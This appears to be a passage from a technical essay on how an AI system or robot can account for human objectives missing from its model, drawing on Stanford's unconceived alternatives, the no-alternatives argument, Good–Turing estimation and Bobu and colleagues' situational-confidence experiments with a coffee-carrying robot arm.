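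Stanford's best-known case concerns heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body produces particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive cells and carry each part's properties to the offspring. On this theory, the parent's body is a link in the causal chain that leads to the child's. In 1875 Francis Galton proposed a common cause instead: parent and child resemble each other because both develop from hereditary material, the "stirp", that passes down the generations without spreading through the rest of the body. According to Sample (2015), *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Stanford's point is that Darwin showed no sign of having considered and rejected a common cause, although it offered an equally promising explanation of the facts he thought central. Galton's idea closely resembles later, successful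 theories.

Stanford's *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* finds "impressive support" for his argument in the episode. *Presume It Not* re-examines the same research and argues that biologists have long known the risk of accepting a theory because it explains the facts best. If so, the record is clearer evidence that scientists' lists of theories were incomplete than that scientists trusted those lists too much.

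The pessimistic induction is an older argument that present theories are probably false because successful past theories turned out to be false. Some critics think that Stanford merely repeats it. Magnus disagrees, because Stanford generalizes about scientists, while the older argument generalizes about theories. We can estimate how many scientists worked between 1800 and 1850, but it is unclear how to count the theories they considered. The difference matters to a designer, who wants to know how well people list the possibilities rather than how often theories fail.

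However, the record is a poor basis for a percentage, and neither Stanford nor his critics offer a rate. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (Muntean, 2022) surveys the replies to Stanford. Some critics object that his detailed cases are few and come from a short period in the history of biology. Others, including Peter Godfrey-Smith, say that today's scientific communities are larger and better connected, and so explore alternatives more thoroughly. Stanford grants that today's communities test theories better but thinks they are worse at conceiving fundamentally new ones, because scientific institutions have become more conservative.

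Magnus adds that an unconceived rival may not have been a serious one at the time. In 1785 every moving object that physicists had observed was slow enough for the effects of special relativity to be negligible. If somebody had proposed relativity then, physicists could reasonably have set it aside, as we set aside the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. Relativity became a serious rival because of later evidence. Magnus argues that under a version of Stanford's argument that counts relativity as a missed rival in 1785, we would have to take every sceptical fantasy seriously now.

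*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* presses the question of which missed rivals are relevant, and tests three answers:

- A rival may be relevant if it is objectively probable. Most of Stanford's historical examples then drop out, because phlogiston and disease-causing miasma do not exist as far as we know, so nobody lost anything by failing to think of them. Each field supplies just one failure, which is that people had not yet thought of the current theory.
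- A rival may be relevant if today's scientists find it plausible. This gives the same thin record.
- A rival may be relevant if the scientists of the time found it plausible. This keeps the examples, but those scientists formed no judgement about theories that had never occurred to them.

Human objectives are easier in this respect because the designer can ask the person, whereas scientists in 1785 had no one comparable to ask. If the robot's list lacks height, the designer can find out whether the omission matters by showing the person the cup carried at two heights and asking whether they care about the difference.

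In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi objects to Stanford's argument by applying the same reasoning to philosophy. The parallel argument is that past philosophers typically failed to conceive of serious objections to their theories, so present philosophers are probably failing too, and we should not believe present philosophical theories. But the view that we should not believe our best scientific theories is itself a philosophical theory, so anyone who accepts Stanford's argument for that view has a reason to disbelieve the view.

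The objection has force against a general ban on belief, but a designer who wants a positive residual credence is not proposing one. One of Mizrahi's examples is closer to the designer's problem than Darwin's case is. He pairs Jeremy Bentham's hedonism of 1789, roughly the view that pleasure is the only thing of value, with an objection that Robert Nozick published in 1974. Hedonism is a proposed list of what matters, with one item on it. But Mizrahi chose his examples because they met objections, so his table cannot show how often proposed lists of what matters fail. He criticizes a famous list of failed scientific theories for the same kind of selection.

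In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom argues, without induction from history, that the likelihood scientists assign to the catch-all could rise sharply as soon as someone formulated a good rival theory. Anyone who calls a theory well confirmed therefore needs a reason to think that no such rival exists. A designer who sets the residual credence near zero needs the same kind of reason, but the argument doesn't determine what credence to use instead.

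Rates from science probably do not apply to human objectives. Stanford's argument concerns remote domains, whereas people have carried cups past each other all their lives and can name most of what bothers them. Still, Darwin missed an available idea despite being able, well informed and interested in the right question, so a designer's sincere belief that a list is complete is weak evidence that it is.

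The analogy with remote domains gets stronger as an AI system moves into situations that nobody has experienced. *The Specification Trap*, discussed earlier, argues in its February 2026 version that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the new contexts that an AI's own operation creates. For example, designers might train an assistant to get explicit approval before it acts, but users who have come to trust the assistant might then approve things they would otherwise have refused. The encoded idea of consent would not distinguish approval influenced by the assistant's rapport with users from other approval, because the distinction had not mattered before. The paper also rejects continual updating as a solution, arguing that each new encoding is open to the next such change.

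This argument is philosophical, not empirical. It supports a probability close to one on the completeness reading, at least for systems that change the world they work in. It does not show how often the misfit will alter a particular choice, and a robot that carries cups along the same desk for a year may never create such a context.

A track record from similar systems can provide a usable figure. Dawid and colleagues sketch this idea for scientific theories and call it the meta-inductive argument. If a new theory resembles earlier ones in the same research programme, and testing has shown how many alternatives those probably had, scientists can use the earlier results as starting probabilities for the new theory. Statisticians call basing priors on past cases in this way empirical Bayes. A robotics team could check, for each of its last ten desk robots, the share of trips on which the person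 wanted something the model could not express. If the shares ranged from 2% to 9%, about 5% would be a sensible start for an eleventh robot in a similar office.

### A search that finds nothing

A designer may also look for missing objectives and fail to find any. Dawid and colleagues ask whether such a failure is evidence. They consider a scientific theory $H$ to which scientists have long sought an alternative without success. From the 1980s onwards, particle physicists treated such a failure as evidence for the Higgs mechanism. They strongly believed that experiments would confirm it, though they had no particular trust in any one detailed model of it.

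The argument has two steps. If few alternatives exist, a search is more likely to find nothing, so finding nothing raises the probability that few exist. If few exist, it is more probable that the theory scientists hold is an adequate one. The paper proves that a failed search therefore raises the probability of $H$, under five conditions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives there are, the failure of the search tells us nothing further about whether $H$ is adequate.
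2. The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult they are to find.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more probable that $H$ is adequate.
5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives, both with positive probability, for which the chance of failure and the probability of $H$ really do differ.

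The number of alternatives may even be infinite, as long as nobody is certain that it is. Dawid and colleagues regard this as their answer to a sceptic, who can reject the conclusion only by being certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

The theorem gives the direction of the change in probability but not its size. To see how much a failed search might change the estimate of the coffee robot's designer, suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the list includes every concern that matters in this office and a 0.8 probability that it lacks five. The designer interviews the staff for a week and hears no new concerns. The interviews are equally likely to be a good or a bad way of drawing out concerns. If five concerns are missing, good interviews turn up none of them 10% of the time, and bad ones turn up none 90% of the time.

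| | Before the interviews | After they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The list lacks nothing that matters here | 20% | 33% |
| The interviews are a bad method | 50% | 77% |

The residual credence falls from 80% to 67%, but the designer also has much more reason to distrust the interviews. Dawid and colleagues note that a failed search may confirm the hypothesis that a problem is too hard for current science more strongly than it confirms $H$, and that which hypothesis gains more can depend on how one measures confirmation. In the table, the chance that the method is bad has risen by more percentage points, while the chance that the list is adequate has grown by a larger factor.

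The independence condition is the one most likely to fail for human objectives. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled it out and proved a more general theorem. An office with many unspoken rules is probably also one where a week of interviews reveals few of them. If missing concerns in the example always went with bad interviews, a week that revealed no missing concerns would raise the chance of an adequate list only from 20% to about 22%. Stanford's history also bears on how likely a search is to find nothing when something is missing. If able people regularly fail to think of available alternatives, finding nothing is likely whether or not something is missing, so it is weak evidence that the list is adequate.

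Other critics doubt that the argument ever provides much support. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s (2015) no alternatives argument*, objects that it cannot persuade an empiricist who does not already accept that something other than empirical data can confirm a theory. Tushar Menon argued that it makes a significant difference only if the priors for the number of alternatives are implausibly tuned. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. This seems fair for particle physics, which has had a run of confirmed predictions. A team that has never checked its earlier lists of objectives against what people turned out to want has no such record, so it should reduce the residual credence only slightly after a search that finds no further objectives.

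Dawid and colleagues also prove a result that gives designers a reason not to base the reserve on the expected number of missing objectives. A person can be 99% sure that at most three alternatives are missing, and certain that the number is finite, yet still have an infinite expected number if the last 1% is spread over larger and larger numbers and thins out slowly enough. The expected number can therefore be infinite even when the probability that a missing objective matters is small.

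### Counting what people have already raised

The most direct evidence comes from the corrections people have made. Suppose people in one office have corrected the robot arm 200 times. After each correction, someone asked what the person wanted, and the designer sorted the answers into 15 concerns. Nine of these came up repeatedly and account for 194 corrections. The other six came up once each. The designer adds all 15 to the robot's model and wants to know how likely the next correction is to come from a concern the model still lacks.

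The Good–Turing estimate answers this kind of question. I. J. Good, whose conditional bet came up earlier, published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. The probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen is approximately

$$\frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Here that is 6 / 200, or 3%.

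The reason becomes clear if we set aside each of the 200 corrections in turn and check whether its concern appears among the other 199. It does for all but six, and each of those six would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest. The share of surprises is therefore 6 in 200. The total number of concerns, 15, does not affect this estimate. If all 15 had come up at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which would mean only that new concerns are rare compared with 200 corrections.

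Six is a small count. Another 200 corrections from the same office could easily have included three or ten concerns that appeared only once, which would have made the estimate 1.5% or 5%.

The 3% is the probability under the decision reading, but it applies to each correction rather than each trip. If people correct the robot on one trip in ten, a new concern comes up on about 0.3% of trips. The 3% also explains why the probability under the completeness reading is so high. If each correction has a 3% chance of raising a new concern, the probability that at least one appears in the next hundred corrections is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

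The robot cannot do this counting alone, because it would log a downward press as a slip rather than a new concern. A person has to ask what each correction was for and record the answer even if the model cannot represent it. The estimate also depends on how that person groups the answers. If "keep away from the laptop" and "keep away from the keyboard" count as separate concerns, more concerns will appear only once and the estimate will rise. A reasonable rule is to group two corrections together if one feature in the model would cover both. Someone who presses three times because they want the cup low has expressed one wish, but logging each press separately would turn a concern seen once into a concern seen three times and lower the estimate from 3% to 2.5%.

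Good–Turing assumes that the next correction comes from the same source as the last 200. In three ordinary situations, either this assumption fails or the estimate is valid but misleading.

**Changed circumstances.** If the arm moves from the office to a hospital ward, the 200 office corrections are no longer a good guide to future ones. The same happens more slowly if the office fills with new staff, or if the robot itself changes how people work, as *The Specification Trap* predicts more capable systems will do. A designer can restart the count after a move, but for the first few weeks the record of similar robots is a better guide than a handful of new corrections.

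**Concerns that people never voice.** The count covers only what people say or do to the robot. It misses someone who is too polite to mention the arm's irritating noise, and a cleaner who finds the spills after everyone has gone home. Demonstrations can have the same gap, as in the work of Merker and colleagues. The robot's own behaviour also limits the corrections it receives. If the arm always happens to carry cups low, nobody will correct its height. A designer can partly compensate by following some people through a day and asking what annoyed them. If they voice only one in five new annoyances to the robot, the estimate rises from 0.3% of trips to 1.5%.

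**Many small omissions or one large one.** The 3% could be thirty rare concerns that each account for one correction in a thousand, or a single concern that accounts for three in a hundred. The estimate is the same, but thirty features are much more work to add than one. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm each omission does. One correction in a thousand might come from a person who dislikes the colour of the mug, or from a person with a severe allergy to something the arm has just touched, and counting corrections gives both the same weight. A designer who worries about the allergy has to account for it in the values assigned to actions, because 200 corrections are too few to reliably estimate the probability of an event that happens once in ten thousand trips.

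### How exact the figure has to be

The three sources give the desk robot's designer figures from well under 1% to perhaps 9%, with the failed search moving them only a little. Whether the spread matters depends on the choice. Keep the earlier values, with stopping worth 0.6 and both routes worth nothing if an omission matters. If $p$ is the probability of B given that the list is good enough, and $r$ is the residual credence, the detour is worth $(1 - r)\,p$. The robot should stop when

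$$r > 1 - \frac{0.6}{p}.$$

At $p$ = 0.875 the threshold is about 31%, so the robot takes the detour at every figure in the range and the designer has no reason to refine the estimate. At $p$ = 0.62 the threshold is about 3%, so the robot goes ahead if the designer chose 1.5% from the corrections and stops if the designer chose 7.7% from the forty concerns. More evidence about omissions is worth collecting for choices like the second, where the robot is only just confident enough to act.

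The comparison covers only the initial reserved probability. Three presses on the arm should change it, but by how much depends on a likelihood, which the catch-all doesn't have. Adding objectives to the model later also raises the question of how much of the reserve each one should use up.

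## Detecting that no represented objective fits

Three presses on the arm should change the coffee robot's credence in the catch-all, but Bayes' rule does not determine by how much unless the catch-all has a likelihood. Engineers who build robots that learn from people have mostly worked around this problem by having the robot use the likelihoods it already has to check whether any represented objective explains what the person just did. If every objective makes the input improbable, the list of objectives is probably incomplete.

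Bobu and colleagues introduced such a check in 2018 for corrections people make by pushing a robot's arm, and extended it to full demonstrations in 2020. They call its result situational confidence, the robot's estimate of how well any of its represented objectives explains the human input it just received.

### Inferring how consistent the person is

The check starts from the rule for human choice given earlier, which roboticists call the noisily rational model. It makes $P(u \mid \theta, \beta)$, the probability of a push $u$ under objective $\theta$, proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, and so judges the push against every other push the person could have made. Most learners fix $\beta$. Bobu and colleagues make it a second unknown, so the robot updates a joint distribution over objectives and values of $\beta$:

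$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta).$$

Suppose the coffee robot considers the values 0, 1 and 2 for $\beta$ and starts with a probability of one sixth on each combination of objective and $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a press has a probability of 0.1 under A (the short path) and 0.2 under B (clear of the laptop), as before. Setting $\beta = 2$ squares the probabilities of the three types of push and rescales them to add up to one, so the probability of a press under B falls to 0.04 / 0.54, or about 0.07. At $\beta = 0$, each type of push has a probability of one third under both objectives.

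| $\beta$ | Probability of three presses under A | Under B | Probability of this $\beta$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 | about nine tenths |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.000003 | 0.0004 | under 1% |

The robot now gives B a probability of 54%, compared with 89% when $\beta$ was fixed at 1. It has learned less because most of the probability has moved to $\beta = 0$, where both objectives predict the presses equally well. If all the probability were at $\beta = 0$, the posterior over objectives would equal the prior.

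After three pushes away from the laptop, $\beta = 2$ instead has 64% of the probability, and B rises to 97%. Someone who wants the cup clear of the laptop pushes it that way, so at least one objective fits the pushes with a high $\beta$, whereas the pushes of someone who wants the cup low are no better than chance under either objective, so $\beta$ is low for both.

Bobu and colleagues turn this into a rule for when the robot should stop and ask the person. It asks if the most probable value of $\beta$ is below a threshold under every objective. After the three presses, 0 is the most probable value under both A and B, so the robot asks. After the three pushes away from the laptop, 2 is the most probable value under B, so it does not.

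Objectives can be compared only if their values are on the same scale. Doubling every value and halving $\beta$ gives the same choice probabilities, so a low $\beta$ could reflect large values in the objective. Bobu and colleagues therefore write each objective as a vector of feature weights and require every vector to have length one. Even then, a given $\beta$ does not mean the same thing in every problem, so they suggest setting the threshold from a few simulated examples.

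### Demonstrations on a seven-jointed arm

In the 2020 work, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a high cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot could represent three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. Its hypothesis space held 19 weightings of these features, and $\beta$ could take nine values between 0.01 and 100. The robot evaluated each demonstration by comparing it with 1,500 alternative trajectories.

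When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the correct objective. Pooling all 12 still identified the correct objective, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration, because two people had passed too close to the laptop.

The participants also tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. The robot's probability spread almost evenly over all 19 weightings at the lowest values of $\beta$, as intended, and pooling the demonstrations made those low values even more probable.

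The result changed when people had the same aim but stood in a different place. Some of their paths avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and from these the robot became highly confident that they cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around themselves and ignored the laptop, which left the robot's confidence low. When all the paths were pooled, confidence stayed low, though the laptop objective had slightly more support than the others.

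The method also made the opposite mistake. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the ideal demonstration dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there. A single human demonstration therefore looked poor under the correct objective, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify that objective with reasonable confidence.

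### Corrections during the task

A robot that someone is pushing has to respond almost at once, and the joint update is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues' faster method estimates $\beta$ from wasted effort. It calculates how a push would change the features the robot knows, and then finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed them equally. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)},$$

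where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ sets the cost of effort.

For a robot that represents only the cup's height, with $\lambda = 1$ and pushes in two dimensions, a push of 1 unit down and 0.3 sideways wastes little effort and gives a $\hat\beta$ of about 11. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives about 0.1, because a person who only wanted the cup lower would have no reason to push so hard sideways. The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms, so a very gentle push gets a high $\hat\beta$ in any direction, although it also changes the robot's objective very little.

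The robot then decides how much to learn from the push. A yes-or-no variable $E$ records whether the features the robot knows can explain the push, and the robot multiplies its usual weight update by the probability that $E$ is true. If that probability is 0, its weights stay the same.

Computing that probability requires a likelihood for the unexplained case, so the faster method does not entirely avoid the catch-all's problem. To supply this likelihood, Bobu and colleagues measured $\hat\beta$ for corrections whose purpose they knew, and fitted one distribution to the explained corrections and another to the unexplained ones. They also assume that an unexplained correction changes the known features at random, with a bell-shaped spread around the robot's current plan. If that spread is extremely wide or extremely narrow, the unexplained case stops affecting the result and the robot learns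 from every correction. They set the width from the same data and regard the lack of an automatic way to set it as a limitation.

Twelve people each corrected the arm while it carried a cup, by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then varied which of these features the robot's model included. The estimate $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher for corrections the model could explain (F(1, 521) = 9.9, p = 0.002). It was close to zero for the other corrections, and it varied widely among the explained ones because some people push more skilfully than others.

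The main user study compared the new method with a standard learner with a fixed $\beta$. Twelve people aged 18 to 30 who had never used the robot corrected its arm in four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot represented the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants saw the path they were meant to teach, practised once, and then did two recorded rounds with each method. When the robot did not represent the feature, they also had to correct any other unwanted changes.

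The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's actual path and those of the ideal one. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating $\beta$ gave significantly lower regret than fixing it (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, estimating $\beta$ made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991). In the tasks with a missing feature, estimating $\beta$ also made the robot's weights change direction less (p = 0.0025). Participants reported less unintended learning, a measure that included having to undo earlier corrections, when the robot estimated $\beta$ (F(1, 7) = 9.15, p = 0.005). They did not rate this method significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted.

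That last result is unsurprising, since neither robot could learn to hold a cup upright without a feature for the cup's angle. Estimating $\beta$ prevented the robot from learning something false about the table but did not teach it what the person wanted. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same corrections experiments with the same statistics, so they count as one study.

### Detectors since 2020

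These experiments are six to eight years old and used a handful of features on simple carrying tasks. Bobu and colleagues did not test how the method degrades on harder tasks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops adjusting its weights and starts learning a new feature when the same estimate, $\hat\beta$, falls below a threshold. Zurek, Bobu and others extended the idea in 2021 to shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control a movement together.

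More recent work gives each feature its own $\beta$. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. The distance from the laptop, for example, will be similar every time if the person attends to it and will vary if they neglect it. The robot compares the variation with simulated demonstrations that did or did not pursue the feature, and finds the most probable set of neglected features. It then names these features to the person, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. It has to ask because a feature also varies when the person doesn't care about it.

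Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. After demonstrations that followed such an explanation, the robot's normalized reward rose by 0.021 on average. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. But the explanation always named the correct feature, so the study tested how much a correct diagnosis helps, not whether the robot can make one. The user study in *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same researchers, also gave the robot the true list of neglected features. In that paper's simulations, Merker and colleagues found that if the detector wrongly marked a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot discarded what it had correctly learned and performed worse until the person had answered enough questions to replace it.

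Neither method can flag a feature missing from the robot's list, such as the cup's height, because the robot has no measurements of how it varies.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

Posterior predictive checking is a general test of fit for Bayesian models. Statisticians fit the model to the data, simulate many new data sets from it, and see how often the simulations are as extreme as the real data in some chosen respect. If they rarely are, the model fits poorly in that respect.

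Suppose the coffee robot has recorded ten pushes, of which seven were downward, two were away from the laptop and one shortened the path. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the robot gives B a probability of 99.9%. Under B, each push has a 0.2 chance of being downward, so ten simulated pushes contain about two downward ones on average. Although the robot is almost certain of B, only about nine in ten thousand of these simulations contain seven or more downward pushes.

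The check needs no likelihood for the catch-all, but the designer has to choose which feature of the data to compare with the model's predictions. If the robot counted pushes that shorten the path, it would find one, which matches the average B predicts, and the check would detect no problem. The figure of nine in ten thousand measures how surprising the data are under the fitted model. It is not the probability that B is right, so the robot cannot subtract it from one to get a probability for the catch-all.

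The check is also lenient, because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. A designer can make it stricter by holding back some pushes and testing the model on those.

A predictive check can also test the low-$\beta$ explanation. If the robot infers $\beta$ from these ten pushes, it assigns a probability of about 98% to $\beta = 0$, meaning that the person pushes at random. But random pushes would go down about a third of the time, and only about 2% of simulations of random pushing contain seven or more downward pushes. Ten downward pushes would occur in only about two in 100,000 simulations. Someone who pushes down ten times in a row is not clumsy, and checking the direction of the pushes can reveal this when the inferred $\beta$ does not.

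### What the detector confuses

A missing objective is only one of several possible causes of a low $\beta$. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method risks "confusing misspecification for slight noise". If the person wants something that the robot cannot represent, but their pushes happen to fit a represented objective fairly well, the robot treats the mismatch as imprecision and learns the wrong objective. This occurred in the demonstrations when paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop.

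Bobu and colleagues also concede that their method cannot distinguish a gap in the list of objectives from a wrong model of the person. The noisily rational model treats people's mistakes as random, but real mistakes are often systematic. For example, someone may always push too far, or think only about the next few seconds. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational can be worse than keeping the prior. This supports Bobu and colleagues' cautious response, since a robot with low confidence stays close to its prior whatever the cause. But Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person, correctly modelled, can reveal more about their objective than a perfectly rational one. A robot that always responds to low confidence by learning less will lose that information.

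The robot may also be wrong about what the person could have done. The noisily rational model compares the chosen push with every available push, so it needs a correct list of those. Suppose the person wants the cup clear of the laptop but can only reach the arm from above, so every push they make is a press. Given that they push at all, a press has a probability of one under every objective and is no evidence for any of them. But the robot assumes they could have pushed sideways, so the presses seem to fit none of its objectives well, and it flags a missing objective even though B is correct.

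Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this error separately from a missing objective. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot can make this mistake even if the shopper's true preferences are among the objectives it considers.

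The simulations used four small grid worlds with patches of lava and a goal square. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, while the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another set. The true reward function was always in the robot's hypothesis space. The simulations covered five kinds of mismatch between the sets, with 24 runs of each. Median regret was zero for every kind because the robot's error often did not change what it did. Mean regret was 2.06 when each set contained routes that the other lacked and only the robot's set contained the best route, compared with at most 0.23 for the other kinds. One run with that mismatch reached 24.7.

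In one such case, the person had only two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set of possible routes also included shorter ones with less lava. Because the person seemed to have rejected these, the robot concluded that the person wanted a long journey through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

Situational confidence would not have detected this. Freedman and colleagues kept $\beta$ fixed, but a robot that estimated it would have got a high value, because the person's route was the best one in the robot's set for someone who liked lava. They note that the mismatch is easy to detect when the person does something the robot thought impossible, and that the robot should then fall back on safe behaviour. They also suggest giving the robot a generous set of assumed options, because mismatches tended to be harmless when the robot's set included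 all of the person's options and the best option was in both sets. The evidence for this is limited, since they mostly chose the sets at random and not to match real human limitations.

Enlarging the list of objectives also makes a misfit harder to detect, because a rich enough hypothesis space can explain almost anything. If the coffee robot's list included "keep the cup away from the ceiling lamp", three presses would fit that objective very well and $\beta$ would be high. The robot would lower the cup in this office for the wrong reason, and would raise it again in a room without a lamp. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting misspecification in expressive spaces. Their remedy is more varied input, since each push may fit some wrong objective but no single wrong objective is likely to fit them all. A designer who replaces three hand-written features with a large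 neural network will therefore get fewer flags, but the absence of a flag will be weak evidence that the robot has the right objective until it has received pushes in many different rooms.

If the robot pools pushes from people who want different things, no single objective will fit all the pushes and $\beta$ will fall, even if each person's objective is on the list. The designer can reduce this risk by keeping a separate record for each person.

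### Whether low confidence is a catch-all

Situational confidence partly resembles a flat catch-all. At $\beta = 0$ the coffee robot gives every type of push a probability of one third, as the flat catch-all did earlier, and three presses raise the probability of $\beta = 0$ much as they raised the residual credence. It also has the flat catch-all's weakness, because the result depends on how the software sorts the pushes. In the demonstration experiments, whether a demonstration looked random depended on which 1,500 trajectories the robot used for comparison, and Bobu and colleagues say they have no theoretical justification for how they generated those trajectories.

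The catch-all hypothesis is that the person wants something other than A or B. In the joint model, the person always wants either A or B, and a low $\beta$ means only that they pursue it erratically, so the probabilities of A and B still add up to one however low $\beta$ becomes.

This matters most when the robot starts out confident. Suppose it already gives B a probability of 90%, perhaps because of earlier pushes from other people. With the joint model, three presses leave B at 91%, and thirty leave it at about 90%. The detour around the laptop is worth at least 0.9 throughout, while stopping is worth 0.6, so a robot that only maximizes expected utility will never stop, however often the person presses.

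Now suppose the robot keeps $\beta$ at 1 and gives a flat catch-all a prior probability of 10%, with 81% on B and 9% on A. The probability of B falls to 63% after three presses and 51% after four. If both routes are worth nothing when the catch-all is true, the robot stops after the fourth press. Both robots have a hypothesis that gives each press a probability of one third, but only the catch-all takes probability away from B.

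Bobu and colleagues make up for this with a flag that makes the robot stop and ask when $\beta$ is low under every objective. The designer has to add this rule, because it doesn't follow from the robot's probabilities and values. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot helping someone at close quarters might instead discard a correction it cannot explain and carry on with its task. The same low $\beta$ can therefore make a robot stop or carry on, depending on the designer's rule.

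The variable $E$ in the faster method is closer to a catch-all, because it stands for the possibility that the known features cannot explain a correction, and its likelihood comes partly from data on real people. However, it applies to single corrections rather than the person's whole objective, so it can allow for someone who cares about both the laptop and the height of the cup. Its likelihood also depends on which features Bobu and colleagues withheld from the robot, and people might push differently if another feature were missing.

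Even when $E$ correctly identifies a press as unexplained, the only effect is that the robot learns less from it. The robot has no feature for height, so it still values a path close to the desk as much as the same path higher up.

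## Valuing actions under an objective the agent cannot state

With a flat likelihood for the catch-all, three downward presses leave the coffee robot with probabilities of about 0.06 for A (the short path), 0.46 for B (a path clear of the laptop) and 0.48 for C (the catch-all). Suppose the robot can now either follow B's route or pause and ask the person what they want. Earlier examples assumed that every route was worthless if C was true, which made the robot stop. A designer who doesn't want to make that assumption can fill in only the columns for A and B in the table below. The numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

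| | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow B's route | 4 | 10 | unknown |
| Pause and ask | 7 | 9 | unknown |
| Route minus asking | −3 | +1 | Δ |

For someone who wants the short path, the detour is more annoying than a question. Someone who wants the cup kept clear of the laptop gets that from the detour and loses a few seconds to the question. Nobody can value the actions this way under C, because C doesn't specify what the person wants.

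### When the catch-all cancels out

Δ is the amount by which the route beats asking if the catch-all is true. To three decimal places the probabilities are 0.058, 0.464 and 0.478, so

$$EU(\text{route}) - EU(\text{asking}) = 0.058 \times (-3) + 0.464 \times 1 + 0.478\,\Delta = 0.290 + 0.478\,\Delta.$$

The agent chooses the route unless its value under the catch-all is more than about 0.61 below the value of asking. The known values run from 4 to 10, so a gap of about a tenth of that range is enough to reverse the choice.

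If both actions are equally good under C, Δ is zero and the catch-all does not affect which action is better, as in the earlier choice between two routes. The route wins by 0.29. A robot without a catch-all would give A a probability of one ninth and B eight ninths, and would value the route at 9.33 and asking at 8.78, so the catch-all roughly halves the margin without changing the choice.

This holds generally. Let $r$ be the residual credence and $D$ the margin between two actions that the robot would calculate from its represented objectives alone, which is 0.56 here. Then

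$$EU(a) - EU(b) = (1 - r)\,D + r\,\Delta.$$

When Δ is zero, the whole expression has the same sign as $D$ for any $r$ below one. With more than two actions, a catch-all that assigns the same value $k$ to all of them adds $rk$ to each and doesn't change their order, however good or bad $k$ is.

Residual credence can therefore affect a choice only if the actions differ in value under the catch-all. The choice reverses when the favoured action is worse under the catch-all by more than $D(1-r)/r$.

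| Residual credence | How much worse than asking the route must be under C |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55 |
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 48% | 0.61 |
| 96% | 0.02 |

Careful work on the prior and the likelihood shows how much weight to give Δ, but not whether Δ is positive or negative.

The numbers in the right-hand column also depend on a choice of scale. The designer made A and B comparable by deciding that a perfect trip is worth 10 under either. If the missing objective is ten times as important to the person, Δ is ten times as large. One convention is to score every objective, including the unknown one, from 0 for the worst available outcome to 10 for the best. This keeps Δ between −10 and 10, but it assumes that an unknown wish matters about as much as a known one.

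### Equal values and extrapolation

Setting Δ to zero has the same effect on the choice as leaving out the catch-all. It seems modest only because the designer has no information about C that favours either action.

Extrapolating from the objectives the robot does represent seems more informative. If the route looks better than asking across the known objectives, perhaps it tends to be better under unknown ones too. Suppose the margin under C is $\kappa$ times the margin $D$ under the known objectives. The total is then $(1 - r + r\kappa)D$, which has the same sign as $D$ whenever $\kappa$ is zero or more. Such extrapolation can make the robot more confident in its choice but never change it. At a residual credence of $r = 0.48$, the choice would flip only if $\kappa$ were below about −1.1, meaning that the unknown objectives would have to oppose the route slightly more strongly than the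 known ones favour it.

The result depends on which average the designer extrapolates from. $D$ weights B eight times as heavily as A, because B predicted the presses better. But if C is true, the person pressing wanted neither, and the presses favored B by accident. The designer could reasonably ignore the presses and weight A and B equally. The route then averages 7 and asking averages 8, so Δ is −1 and the robot asks.

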